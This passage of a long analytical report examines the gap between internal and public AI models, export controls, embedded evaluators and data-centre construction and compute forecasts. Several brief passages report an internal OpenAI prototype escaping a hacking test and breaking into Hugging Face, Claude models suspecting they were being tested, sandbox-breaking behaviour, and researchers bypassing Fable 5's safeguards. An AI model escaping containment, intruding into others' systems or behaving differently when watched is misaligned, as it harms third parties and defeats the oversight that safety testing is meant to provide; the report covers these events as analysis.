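It is also unclear how much distillation has shortened the gap. If the private benchmarks are right, the gap is eight to ten months, only 1.5 to 5 months shorter than the expected 11.5 to 13. More efficient Chinese methods or uncounted chips could account for some of that difference.

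On balance, Heim was right that V3 and R1 came too early to show that the controls had failed. His prediction of a growing shortage has held up well for domestic hardware and for serving users. The efficiency argument better explains why Chinese models have stayed so close, but there is still little evidence that scarcity caused the efficiency.

A new American rule will start another delay between export controls and their effect on Chinese models. From 19 November 2026, it will require a licence for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, just over a third of the number of chips DeepSeek used for V3.

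Tencent has already warned that its model training will slow. But Chinese models released in early 2027 may still have been trained on chips that their developers rented before the rule. With a twelve-month lag, new models would not be a fair test of the rule until about the end of 2027. It could take longer for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips.

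## Models that exist before the public can use them

Leading developers usually have working models that outsiders can't use yet. The delay before release is hard to measure because outsiders usually learn when a model was released but not when it first worked. More is publicly known about the four models in the table than about most.

| Model | First known to exist | Announced | Limited access | General release |
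|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | November 2023, as Q* | September 2024 | None announced beforehand | September 2024 (preview), December 2024 (full version) |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | July 2025 | July 2025 | None announced | Unclear |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None, but the comparable Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 2026 | September 2026 | None announced | Apparently none by early December 2026 |

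### o1 and the Olympiad model

In November 2023, the press reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which led to o1. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and Buck and Anders get their figure of ten months from these two dates. The full version followed in December, thirteen months after the press reports. But Q* may have been an early experiment, and OpenAI has not said when it finished training o1 itself, so the finished model may have existed for much less than ten months before the preview.

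The reports told outsiders little more than a name. OpenAI was secretive about its method, which used reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason at length, and Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the method. Watching data centres would not have revealed this change, one of the biggest in AI that year, because it came from a training method rather than a bigger cluster.

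OpenAI revealed its Olympiad model much sooner. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the company didn't plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a core team of three researchers spent only two months on the final push. The model was therefore probably very new when OpenAI announced it, and almost all of the holding period came afterwards.

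Outsiders learned that the model could solve about five very hard problems, but not how often it failed, what it cost to run or how well it did other work. GPT-5, a different model, came out a few weeks later, so anyone who judged OpenAI by it would have underestimated how well the company's best model could do mathematics.

OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek later promised a "much better version" in the coming months and said that public releases now had to be highly polished, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. It is unclear which public model, if any, was that version. In February 2026, OpenAI again showed outsiders an internal model's work without letting them use the model. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the model's attempts at ten research-level problems set by mathematicians.

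### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to the company's system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Outsiders learned of the model on 26 March, because Anthropic had accidentally left draft blog posts publicly accessible. DataLearnerAI's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card深度解读* (2026), which cites *Fortune* for the leak, says the drafts described the model as far ahead of all others in cybersecurity.

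Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave about 50 companies and institutions access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws. It also published the model's 244-page system card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never published one for a model it wasn't selling. The test results came out six weeks after internal use began, although Buck and Anders write that it was a month. The leak came closer to one month after internal use began.

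On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stricter safeguards. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price. The public therefore got roughly Mythos Preview's level of ability fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff did and nine weeks after the first partners.

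Anthropic used part of the wait to build safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers the requests they flag. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a whole class of requests. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

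Fable 5's first public release lasted three days. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that older public models could find the same flaws. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. For almost three weeks, the best model Anthropic offered the public was weaker than Fable 5, although the company's technology had not got worse.

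Anthropic has kept this division between Fable and Mythos. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Version 5.2 of both followed on 9 November. Security professionals can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme, according to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. A second programme covers the life sciences.

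Access to Mythos is therefore wider than it was in June, when Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no clear timeline for expanding it. Companies with a Claude Enterprise subscription can now also use Mythos 5.2 indirectly, through a tool that scans their code for flaws, but there is still no unrestricted public version.

The difference between what the public and Anthropic's partners can use now depends mainly on the subject. Someone who tests Fable 5.2 on ordinary programming gets a good idea of what Mythos 5.2 can do. But according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Opus 4.8 answers high-risk cybersecurity tasks instead, so the tester would be measuring a model from May.

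Restricting a model helps defenders only if they act before attackers get something similar. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats this as a race with random finishing times. Let *d* be the rate per year at which defenders put protection in place, *a* the rate at which attackers obtain a comparable model some other way, and *t* the length of the restriction in years. The chance that the defenders finish first, before the restriction ends, is:

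chance of a useful head start = d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × t))

Commey sets *a* to 0.95 as a baseline and varies *d* from 1 to 4. With those values, a nine-week restriction gives defenders a 15 to 46% chance of a useful head start. An eight-month restriction, about as long as the one on Mythos's hacking abilities so far, gives them a 37 to 78% chance. The rates are illustrative, but a difference like this could be why a developer would release most of a model's abilities quickly and hold back a few for much longer.

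### The mathematics model

In September 2026, OpenAI said an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid motion. Later that month, it said an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

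On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with 372 groups of related results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, confirms that they came from the model that had solved Navier-Stokes. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9% of them. Each result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's expensive subscription service.

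These details made the October release more informative than the Olympiad announcement, because outsiders could estimate a success rate and a cost. They could also check the work, and about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can verify, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that some of the results without such code could have problems, and promised to fix them quickly. But outsiders still couldn't give the model their own problems, or find out how good it was at anything except mathematics.

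A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI had objected to this arrangement a week earlier. It asked AI companies to stop testing hard mathematical problems on private models, warning of a "two-tier system" in which the companies would get ahead of everyone else in the field. It also asked them to publish the prompts, time and computing cost for each result.

OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Each result took three hours, so the cost of computing a single answer is unlikely to be what is delaying the release. Offering the model to millions of users would take far more chips than testing it on 4,000 problems, so a shortage of chips may still be a reason for the delay.

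GPT-6 Astra's first public results were mathematical and appeared in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI released the model about five weeks later, in the same week as Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). A mathematical announcement can therefore be an early sign of a new public model, but the wait was much longer for the Olympiad model.

### How large is the gap?

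*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that companies increasingly keep their most capable systems to themselves. Its main example is the Olympiad model. Acharya and Delaney expect the gap between internal and public models to widen because a model that speeds up AI research is most valuable to a developer when its competitors don't have it. Google, for example, was already using AI to write more than a quarter of its new code, and gave its engineers a coding assistant that nobody outside could use. The article also suggests that some important systems might never be released.

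They also thought the wait could be useful, because companies could let cybersecurity firms find and fix flaws before attackers had equally good models. Anthropic did almost exactly this with Mythos Preview seven months later. Their explanation of the incentives is convincing, but one example from 2025 could not show that the gap was already growing.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the gap is small for now. He estimates it at 2.5 months, which is a personal judgement rather than an average of release dates. He imagines choosing between a job at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know some months from now. He asks how many months ahead the crystal ball would have to reach to be as useful as the job for making AI go well.

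He thinks the most valuable private information is about how companies train their models to be safe and how their staff react when something goes wrong. Early knowledge of new models comes second. He ranks new algorithms last, because few of the secret ones have mattered for safety and open-weight models aren't far behind.

He thinks early knowledge of models matters little because competition now forces companies to release them quickly. OpenAI could wait seven months with GPT-4 because it had a large lead, but he doubts it could wait that long again. Employees also know little about other companies' secrets, and DeepSeek V3 surprised many people inside American AI companies as well as outside them. The employees he asked gave a similar median estimate, though he would like to see a proper survey.

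Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee has more than half of the extra information the chief executive has. If the value of information simply adds up, the chief executive's extra information would be worth less than five months of foresight.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Shlegeris measures what a well-connected researcher can find out, while Acharya and Delaney look at which models exist and who can use them. For Mythos Preview, the gap in what researchers could find out lasted at most six weeks, until Anthropic published detailed test results. The gap in access lasted fifteen weeks, except for hacking, where it still hasn't closed.

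Neither gap has an obvious trend, but the starting dates are too vague for a handful of models to show whether the gaps have become longer or shorter. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released one version in June 2024 and an improved one in October. The wait was two to five months if he meant the first version and six to nine if he meant the second. He also didn't say whether "trained" included post-training.

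The wait before release also affects comparisons between open-weight and closed models. Commey reports that, in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If those closed models had existed inside their companies for fifteen weeks before release, the open-weight models would be about seven and a half to ten and a half months behind the models available to insiders.

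Shlegeris expects the gap to shrink at first and then perhaps grow a great deal. If one company's AI systems speed up its own research enough to put it clearly ahead, it will feel less pressure to release its best models. Gossip between companies may also dwindle, and companies may sell more finished products, such as research assistants, which reveal less about the underlying model. Acharya and Delaney describe a similar mechanism, so the two sides disagree more about the present than about the future.

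The gap in ability between unreleased and public models could grow even if the wait stayed the same. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 2.5-month wait corresponds to a gap of about 3 points. If AI-assisted research tripled that rate, the gap would be almost 9 points, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

### Do companies keep finished models in reserve?

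Some commentators suspect that American companies hold back finished models until a competitor catches up. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 and topped Artificial Analysis's general index. Taboga finds this sequence consistent with such a strategy but writes that no public evidence confirms it.

Anthropic can't have trained Opus 5 in a few days, so the model must have existed before K3 came out. But every model exists before its release, while the company tests it and prepares to serve it. Holding Opus 5 in reserve would mean that Anthropic had finished this work and was waiting for a reason to release the model, and nobody outside the company knows whether that was the case.

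When a company releases a model soon after a competitor does, the timing is also quite likely to be a coincidence. Anthropic released Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 between 28 May and 9 November, an average of about one every six weeks. If the timing were random, any given week would have about a one-in-six chance of a release. With three companies releasing models at that rate, at least one would do so in about 42% of weeks.

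OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a week after Fable 5.1, but it had announced Astra about five weeks earlier, and rumours had pointed to a release earlier in the summer. Someone who knew only the release dates could easily be misled into thinking that OpenAI had kept the model ready to follow Fable 5.1. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of its work on models after one of its systems broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The pause may explain at least part of the delay.

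Google's autumn releases are also ambiguous. Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counted four new Google models in seven weeks. Training a large model from scratch usually takes months, so Google must have been working on several of them at once. But a company that releases models this fast doesn't seem to be stockpiling them. One of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on Artificial Analysis's index while only selected users had access, so even the top model on a public ranking may not be available to the public.

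Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company withholding a finished model that was better than anything it sold, but Anthropic did so openly and gave its reasons. The lack of evidence that companies secretly hold back models is not very reassuring, because a well-kept secret would leave no evidence. A better test would be to compare the date a company's staff began using each model with the date of its release. Anthropic published the date its staff began using Mythos Preview. If all developers did this for every model, outsiders could see whether long waits tended to end just after a competitor's release.

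### What outsiders can learn without access

System cards are the most detailed public source on new models, but they normally come out with the model, so they give no warning of a release. The developer also decides what to include, and can leave out the hardware, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Test results are also becoming harder to interpret. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, which makes it harder to predict from tests how they will behave in real use.

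Anthropic also publishes risk reports. Under its policy, these should cover a model that only its staff can use if that model poses significant extra risks. It released one on 24 February 2026, the day its staff first got access to Mythos Preview, but the report apparently didn't mention the model. Anthropic may not yet have known how dangerous it was, but the report would have left readers unaware that a much stronger model was already in use.

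According to Buck and Anders, California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, requires companies to report every three months on risks from models they use internally. These reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the public. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after it began using the model. With a similar wait, a company could start using a model just after one report and announce it before the next was due.

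Outsiders sometimes learn about an unreleased model by accident. The system that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was an internal OpenAI prototype that had escaped from a test of its hacking abilities. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI described it as "never intended for public release" and said it had since been deactivated and encrypted. The public might never have heard of it without the break-in. A model that is never released has no release delay to measure, but it can still affect people outside the company.

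Governments and specialist testers can see some models before the public does. Anthropic has promised designated US government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. The UK AI Security Institute and METR both tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release. Such testers usually get access when a model is nearly ready, which may be long after the company's own staff began using it.

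Some evaluators now work inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own staff and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

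OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Even a two- or three-month delay could remove most of the foresight that Shlegeris thinks inside access provides. Evaluators may still be able to tell the public whether a company manages its internal models safely, even if they can't reveal what the next model will do.

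METR now has people inside both companies, so it is unusually well placed to notice if the gap starts to grow. How much it can say will depend on what the companies consider confidential, which can be contentious, as a dispute at OpenAI has shown. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

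The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. The three also fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared. If employees become more cautious, evaluators and researchers such as Shlegeris will find it harder to learn about unreleased models, whatever the formal agreements allow.

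## Longer construction times and the forecast of slower progress

Before a developer can train a model and decide when to release it, someone has to fund and build the data centre. In 2025, Epoch AI forecast that this stage would take longer as projects grew, which would slow compute growth and AI progress. Many construction projects have since run late, but investors have been much less cautious than the forecast assumed.

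### The forecast

The forecast is about lead time, and a developer's lead time depends on how much compute it wants.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
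| Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Pay for a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The lead time grows from almost nothing at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion, a span of four tenfold increases. Epoch AI therefore uses the rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

Epoch AI valued OpenAI's compute at more than $15 billion in 2025 and thought it was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI expected it around 2035.

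A five-year delay may seem too long, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold increases. But the delays add up if investors wait for the results of each expansion before they pay for the next. At 2.2-fold a year, the growth takes 5.3 yearly steps. The extra lead time rises from zero to 1.8 years along the way, so it averages 0.9 years per step:

total delay = 5.3 steps × 0.9 years = 4.8 years

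If investors kept ordering on the old schedule, the cluster would be delayed only by the last project's extra 1.8 years of construction and would arrive around 2032. Most of the forecast delay therefore depends on how investors behave rather than on how long construction takes.

Epoch AI expected investors to wait because nobody knows how much revenue larger models will generate. The second phase of Colossus 1 needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousand times as much compute would cost at least $10 trillion. An investor who instead expands tenfold at a time can stop after a disappointing result. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

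The size of the effect was uncertain. The original article gives eight months per tenfold increase in one place but describes four as plausible. By the calculation above, eight months would mean a delay of about three years, and four months a delay of about a year and a half. xAI also built its first cluster in 122 days, which showed that a determined company could build faster than usual. The forecast applies to a developer's whole stock of chips, and Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of that stock.

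### From groundbreaking to a gigawatt

A site with 1 GW of total facility power typically costs about $30 billion, so it should take two to three years to build by Epoch AI's estimate. In November 2025, Epoch AI's times for the sites it was tracking ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Some were projections, including dates in 2026 for five sites. The table compares these five projections with the IT power that Epoch AI estimated in late November 2026. The last column multiplies IT power by 1.2 and 1.4, the usual ratios of total power to IT power.

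| Site | Projected date for 1 GW | IT power | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.24–1.45 GW |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1.50–1.74 GW |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026 | 636 MW | 0.76–0.89 GW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 676 MW | 0.81–0.95 GW |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | 824 MW | 0.99–1.15 GW |

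Two sites had clearly passed 1 GW, and Abilene was close to it or just above. The Microsoft and Meta sites were probably still below 1 GW eight and six months after their projected dates, although the usual error in such estimates is large enough that either could have reached it. Colossus 2 probably passed 1 GW by mid-June, up to four months late but only about 15 months after xAI began clearing the land.

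Fast early construction at a data centre can mislead observers about later progress. At Abilene, Crusoe finished the first two buildings in record time, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026). It began the third and fourth in March 2025 and planned to finish them a year later, but they were still not online in June 2026. During the first winter, problems with power and cooling equipment shut the site down for days at a time.

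Expected dates for later sites have moved in both directions. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be complete in September 2027, but its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2028. The expected date for Meta's Hyperion site has moved earlier, from late 2029 or 2030 to 2028. The plans for both sites may have changed between estimates.

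Most of these delays last months, and the largest sites have kept growing despite them. Epoch AI reported in September that the record for IT power at one site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. So the measurements support the estimate of two to three years for a very large data centre, but they can't yet show whether the next tenfold increase will add another year.

### Announced, contracted and operating capacity

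Surveys of the whole industry suggest a worse outlook. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data centres, totalling 16 GW, due to open in 2026 and expected 30 to 50% of them to be late. In February, up to 11 GW of that capacity showed no sign of construction, which typically takes 12 to 18 months (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026).

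SemiAnalysis rejected estimates that half of 2026 US data-centre capacity was in trouble. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that these estimates count announcements from inexperienced developers who had no realistic chance of opening data centres that year. Over six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its own end-of-year forecast by about 1% for data centres that the biggest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those they lease. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, so it has an interest in discrediting rival figures. But Latitude Media also reported that delays were worst among smaller and newer builders.

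Knuhtsen and colleagues also describe serious delays. In New Jersey, a developer with no previous American data centre promised the cloud company Nebius 50 MW in four months and took ten or eleven. In New Mexico, a large Oracle site for OpenAI's Stargate project depends on a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review. SemiAnalysis now expects the first power there in 2029, whereas Epoch AI's November ranking gave 2028 as the completion date for the whole site.

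Despite such delays, OpenAI passed its 10 GW goal years early by signing contracts, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explains. It had added 3 GW in the previous 90 days, far too quickly for new construction. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that Amazon supplied 2 GW of that, and that OpenAI had paused a project in Britain and dropped one in Norway.

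Companies can sign a contract years before a data centre is working. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) describes a site in Texas that should eventually have 857 MW of IT power but had none in July. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* reports that some customers can also cancel if a site is late. OpenAI's early success is therefore evidence that companies are willing to commit money, but it is weak evidence of how fast anyone can build.

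Construction starts are a better early sign of a slowdown. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed* (2026) uses satellite images to date the first foundations and steel at more than 1,300 American buildings. Developers started building 8.4 GW of capacity between July and September 2026, 28% less than in the previous quarter. October was the second-biggest month on record, but three buildings accounted for more than a third of its 4.6 GW, so a few large projects can change the totals substantially. Overall, 58 GW was under construction, compared with 65 GW in operation. Even if starts fell sharply now, these projects would keep adding capacity for a year or two.

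### Did investors wait?

Investors have not behaved as the forecast assumed. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans for this plan. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres that were not yet under construction.

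The lenders asked for protection, and Broadcom, which helps make the chips, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The other $4.5 billion doesn't have that guarantee and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. The lenders are paying out the chip loan in about 16 stages, each of which depends on the delivery of equipment, not on how much Anthropic earns from it.

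The forecast underestimated how much investors could learn from models trained on older hardware. They could watch sales of Anthropic's existing models without waiting for the new data centres to produce one. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025 and a faster increase than the 2.2-fold growth Epoch AI had started from.

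Money could still become a limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth will then depend more on lenders, who may lose confidence.

### When the spare compute runs out

Epoch AI now also expects a slowdown because OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it, and that share can't rise above 100%. Together they used an estimated 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's example, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, so their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

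The world's stock grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If that rate continued and the two companies still grew fourfold a year, their share would reach 80% in a little over three years, or early 2029. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip makers and builders could supply new capacity. To sustain fourfold growth, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

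AI progress would continue if compute grew more slowly, because developers would still be adding chips, and chips and methods would still be improving. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much progress would slow. It uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do the software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

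In their model, ability depends on training compute and methods, and developers find better methods by running experiments, which also need compute. Because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates, the model implies:

future growth of time horizon = future growth of compute × (past growth of time horizon ÷ past growth of compute)

If the growth rate of compute on a logarithmic scale halves, the time horizon takes fourteen months to double instead of seven. Under OpenAI's spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028, and a model that completes half of one-month tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. A model that completes 80% of them is delayed by seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

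A limited test supports the model. Within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, time horizon rose with training compute at a fairly constant rate, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not the number of researchers, limits the search for better methods. If AI systems can do much of the research with less compute, progress could continue at its old pace even with fewer new chips. The calculation also omits the lag between hardware and models. If that lag is twelve months, the public would not see the effects of a 2028 slowdown until 2029.

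### Why developers can't just train for longer

A developer that can't get more chips could train each model for longer, but only up to a point. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagine a developer who has to finish a model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the chips more time, but starting later gives the developer better chips. With a fixed budget, the total is:

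compute by the deadline = chip performance at the start × length of the run

If chip performance per dollar grows exponentially at a rate *g* per year, the best length for a training run is 1 ÷ *g* years, or about 3.6 years when *g* = 0.281. Better methods and bigger budgets shorten the best length because they give the developer more reasons to start late.

| What improves while the developer waits | Longest sensible run |
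|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 1.2 years |
| Chips, methods and budget | 6.5 months |
| Chips, methods and budget, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

The limit of about nine months comes from a later calculation by Epoch AI. It gives 8.6 months, assuming that methods become three times as efficient each year and chips 1.35 times as efficient. If one developer trains for eighteen months and a competitor starts nine months later with the same budget and deadline, the competitor gets about 2.9 times as much effective compute from each month of training. It therefore finishes with about 43% more in half the time.

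Longer training runs provided about a third of the growth in training compute after 2018. If run lengths keep growing at their recent rate, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Further growth in compute would then have to come from more or better chips, just as construction times become a greater obstacle.

A forum analysis of 95 real training runs found little evidence that developers make decisions in this way. The chips were about two and a half years old on average, and shorter runs did not use better ones. New chips come out every year or two, so a developer that waits three months often gains nothing. It can also use its chips for other work after the run, so getting the most from them in a single run matters less. The analysis rejected the model as a description of how developers choose, but not the limit itself. The longest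 run in the data took six months, so the limit is a reasonable upper bound but a poor predictor of how long a particular run will last.

### What the November 2026 share fall showed

A data centre financed in late 2026 may not open until 2028, and a public model trained there may not appear until 2029. Share prices move much sooner. On 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% and Nvidia lost 9.3%, more than $440 billion of its market value, according to Financial Express' *$1 trillion tech wipeout*.

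*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, gives several reasons for the fall in tech stocks. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and investors feared that the party would slow the construction of data centres. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028 at risk. Higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller cloud companies to borrow, and investors doubted that the enormous spending on AI would pay off.

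None of these reasons was that AI models had stopped improving. Shares fell most at chip makers and at companies that borrow to build data centres, such as CoreWeave, which was down 12% during the day. Alphabet, which develops the Gemini models, closed only 2.2% lower. That pattern fits worries about construction and finance, although Alphabet's other businesses would have limited its fall in any case. Four days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which had more than doubled the previous generation's score on the Remote Labor Index.

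Something similar had happened in July 2024, when the Nasdaq 100 index lost about $1 trillion in a day. Wittenstein (2024), in *$1 trn rout hits Nasdaq 100 over AI jitters*, attributes the fall to doubts about how soon AI investments would pay off. Less than two months later, OpenAI released the preview of o1, which began a period of faster progress. The investors' doubts may still have been justified, because a model can improve quickly and still earn less than it cost, especially if competitors soon offer something as good for less.

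Falling share prices can still affect what AI can do later. If lenders refuse to finance projects that would have started in late 2026, developers will have fewer chips in 2028 than they planned. Models released before then will mostly come from data centres that companies have already financed, so outsiders who test them won't see the effect of the lost investment for two or three years.
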